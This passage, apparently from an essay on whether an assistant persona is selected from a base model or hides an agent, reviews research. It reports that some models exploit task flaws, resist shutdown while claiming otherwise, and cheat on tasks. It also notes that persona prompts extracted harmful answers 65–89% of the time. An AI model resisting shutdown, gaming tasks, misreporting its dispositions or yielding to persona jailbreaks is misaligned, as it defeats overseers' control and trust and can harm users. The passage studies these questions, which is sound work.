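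Characters with bad goals are the most direct test of the thesis. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading post-trained models play 800 fictional characters, and an AI judge took off points for behaviour that did not fit a character's listed traits. The average score fell steadily with the character's morality:

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
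| Good but flawed | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The biggest drop was between flawed heroes and egoists, so the models had trouble with ordinary selfishness as well as cruelty. They often replaced a villain's scheming with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not test base models, and subtle villains may simply be harder to write.

Lu and colleagues also tried prompts that told a model to become a character likely to help with harmful requests. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests on their own. Post-training seems to have made bad characters less likely and less convincing without removing them. We would expect the first change from the formula, because multiplying a character's probability by a small number lowers it without making it zero. The formula does not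 explain why a character should become less convincing once the prompt has established who is speaking, unless the reward also penalised convincing bad characters.

### Findings that would separate the two views

Playing a character badly is weak evidence that a network has goals of its own, because a limited simulator would also make mistakes. The evidence would be stronger if the mistakes served the same end across many different characters. For example, a model might play a banker, a pirate and a chess player who wants to lose, and all three might find excuses to keep the program running. If the assistant does not care about staying on when it speaks for itself, its traits carrying over into the other roles would not explain these excuses.

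A reader of *the void* raised a related doubt about current models. Some exploit flaws in their tasks or resist being shut down, but when asked, the assistant says it would not resist shutdown. The reader concluded that the character the model has absorbed may differ from the one developers tried to create. Either an agent behind the assistant or a muddled or dishonest character would explain the mismatch.

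The same reader proposed an experiment in which developers would train a model to behave like a well-documented real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, and reward it for consistency with that person's writings. If the misbehaviour went away, the vagueness of the usual assistant was probably the cause. For a clear answer, the Lincoln model would also need the same reward training on difficult tasks as other models. If it still cheated on those tasks in ways that made no sense for Lincoln, that would support the agent view.

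Researchers could also look for the parts of the network used for planning. The selection view predicts that the assistant plans with the same machinery that the base model uses for characters in stories. The agent view predicts new machinery that stays active whichever character is speaking. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. This is only modest evidence for the selection view, because a few new features could matter a great deal and current tools may be better at finding old ones.

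Repeating these tests at several points during reward training would be especially useful. Marks and colleagues have the impression that the persona selection model predicted assistants' behaviour at least as well after developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025 as it did before. If the agent view is right, the coin test and the search for shared aims should give stronger results as reward training continues, even when prompts make it very clear that someone other than the assistant is speaking.
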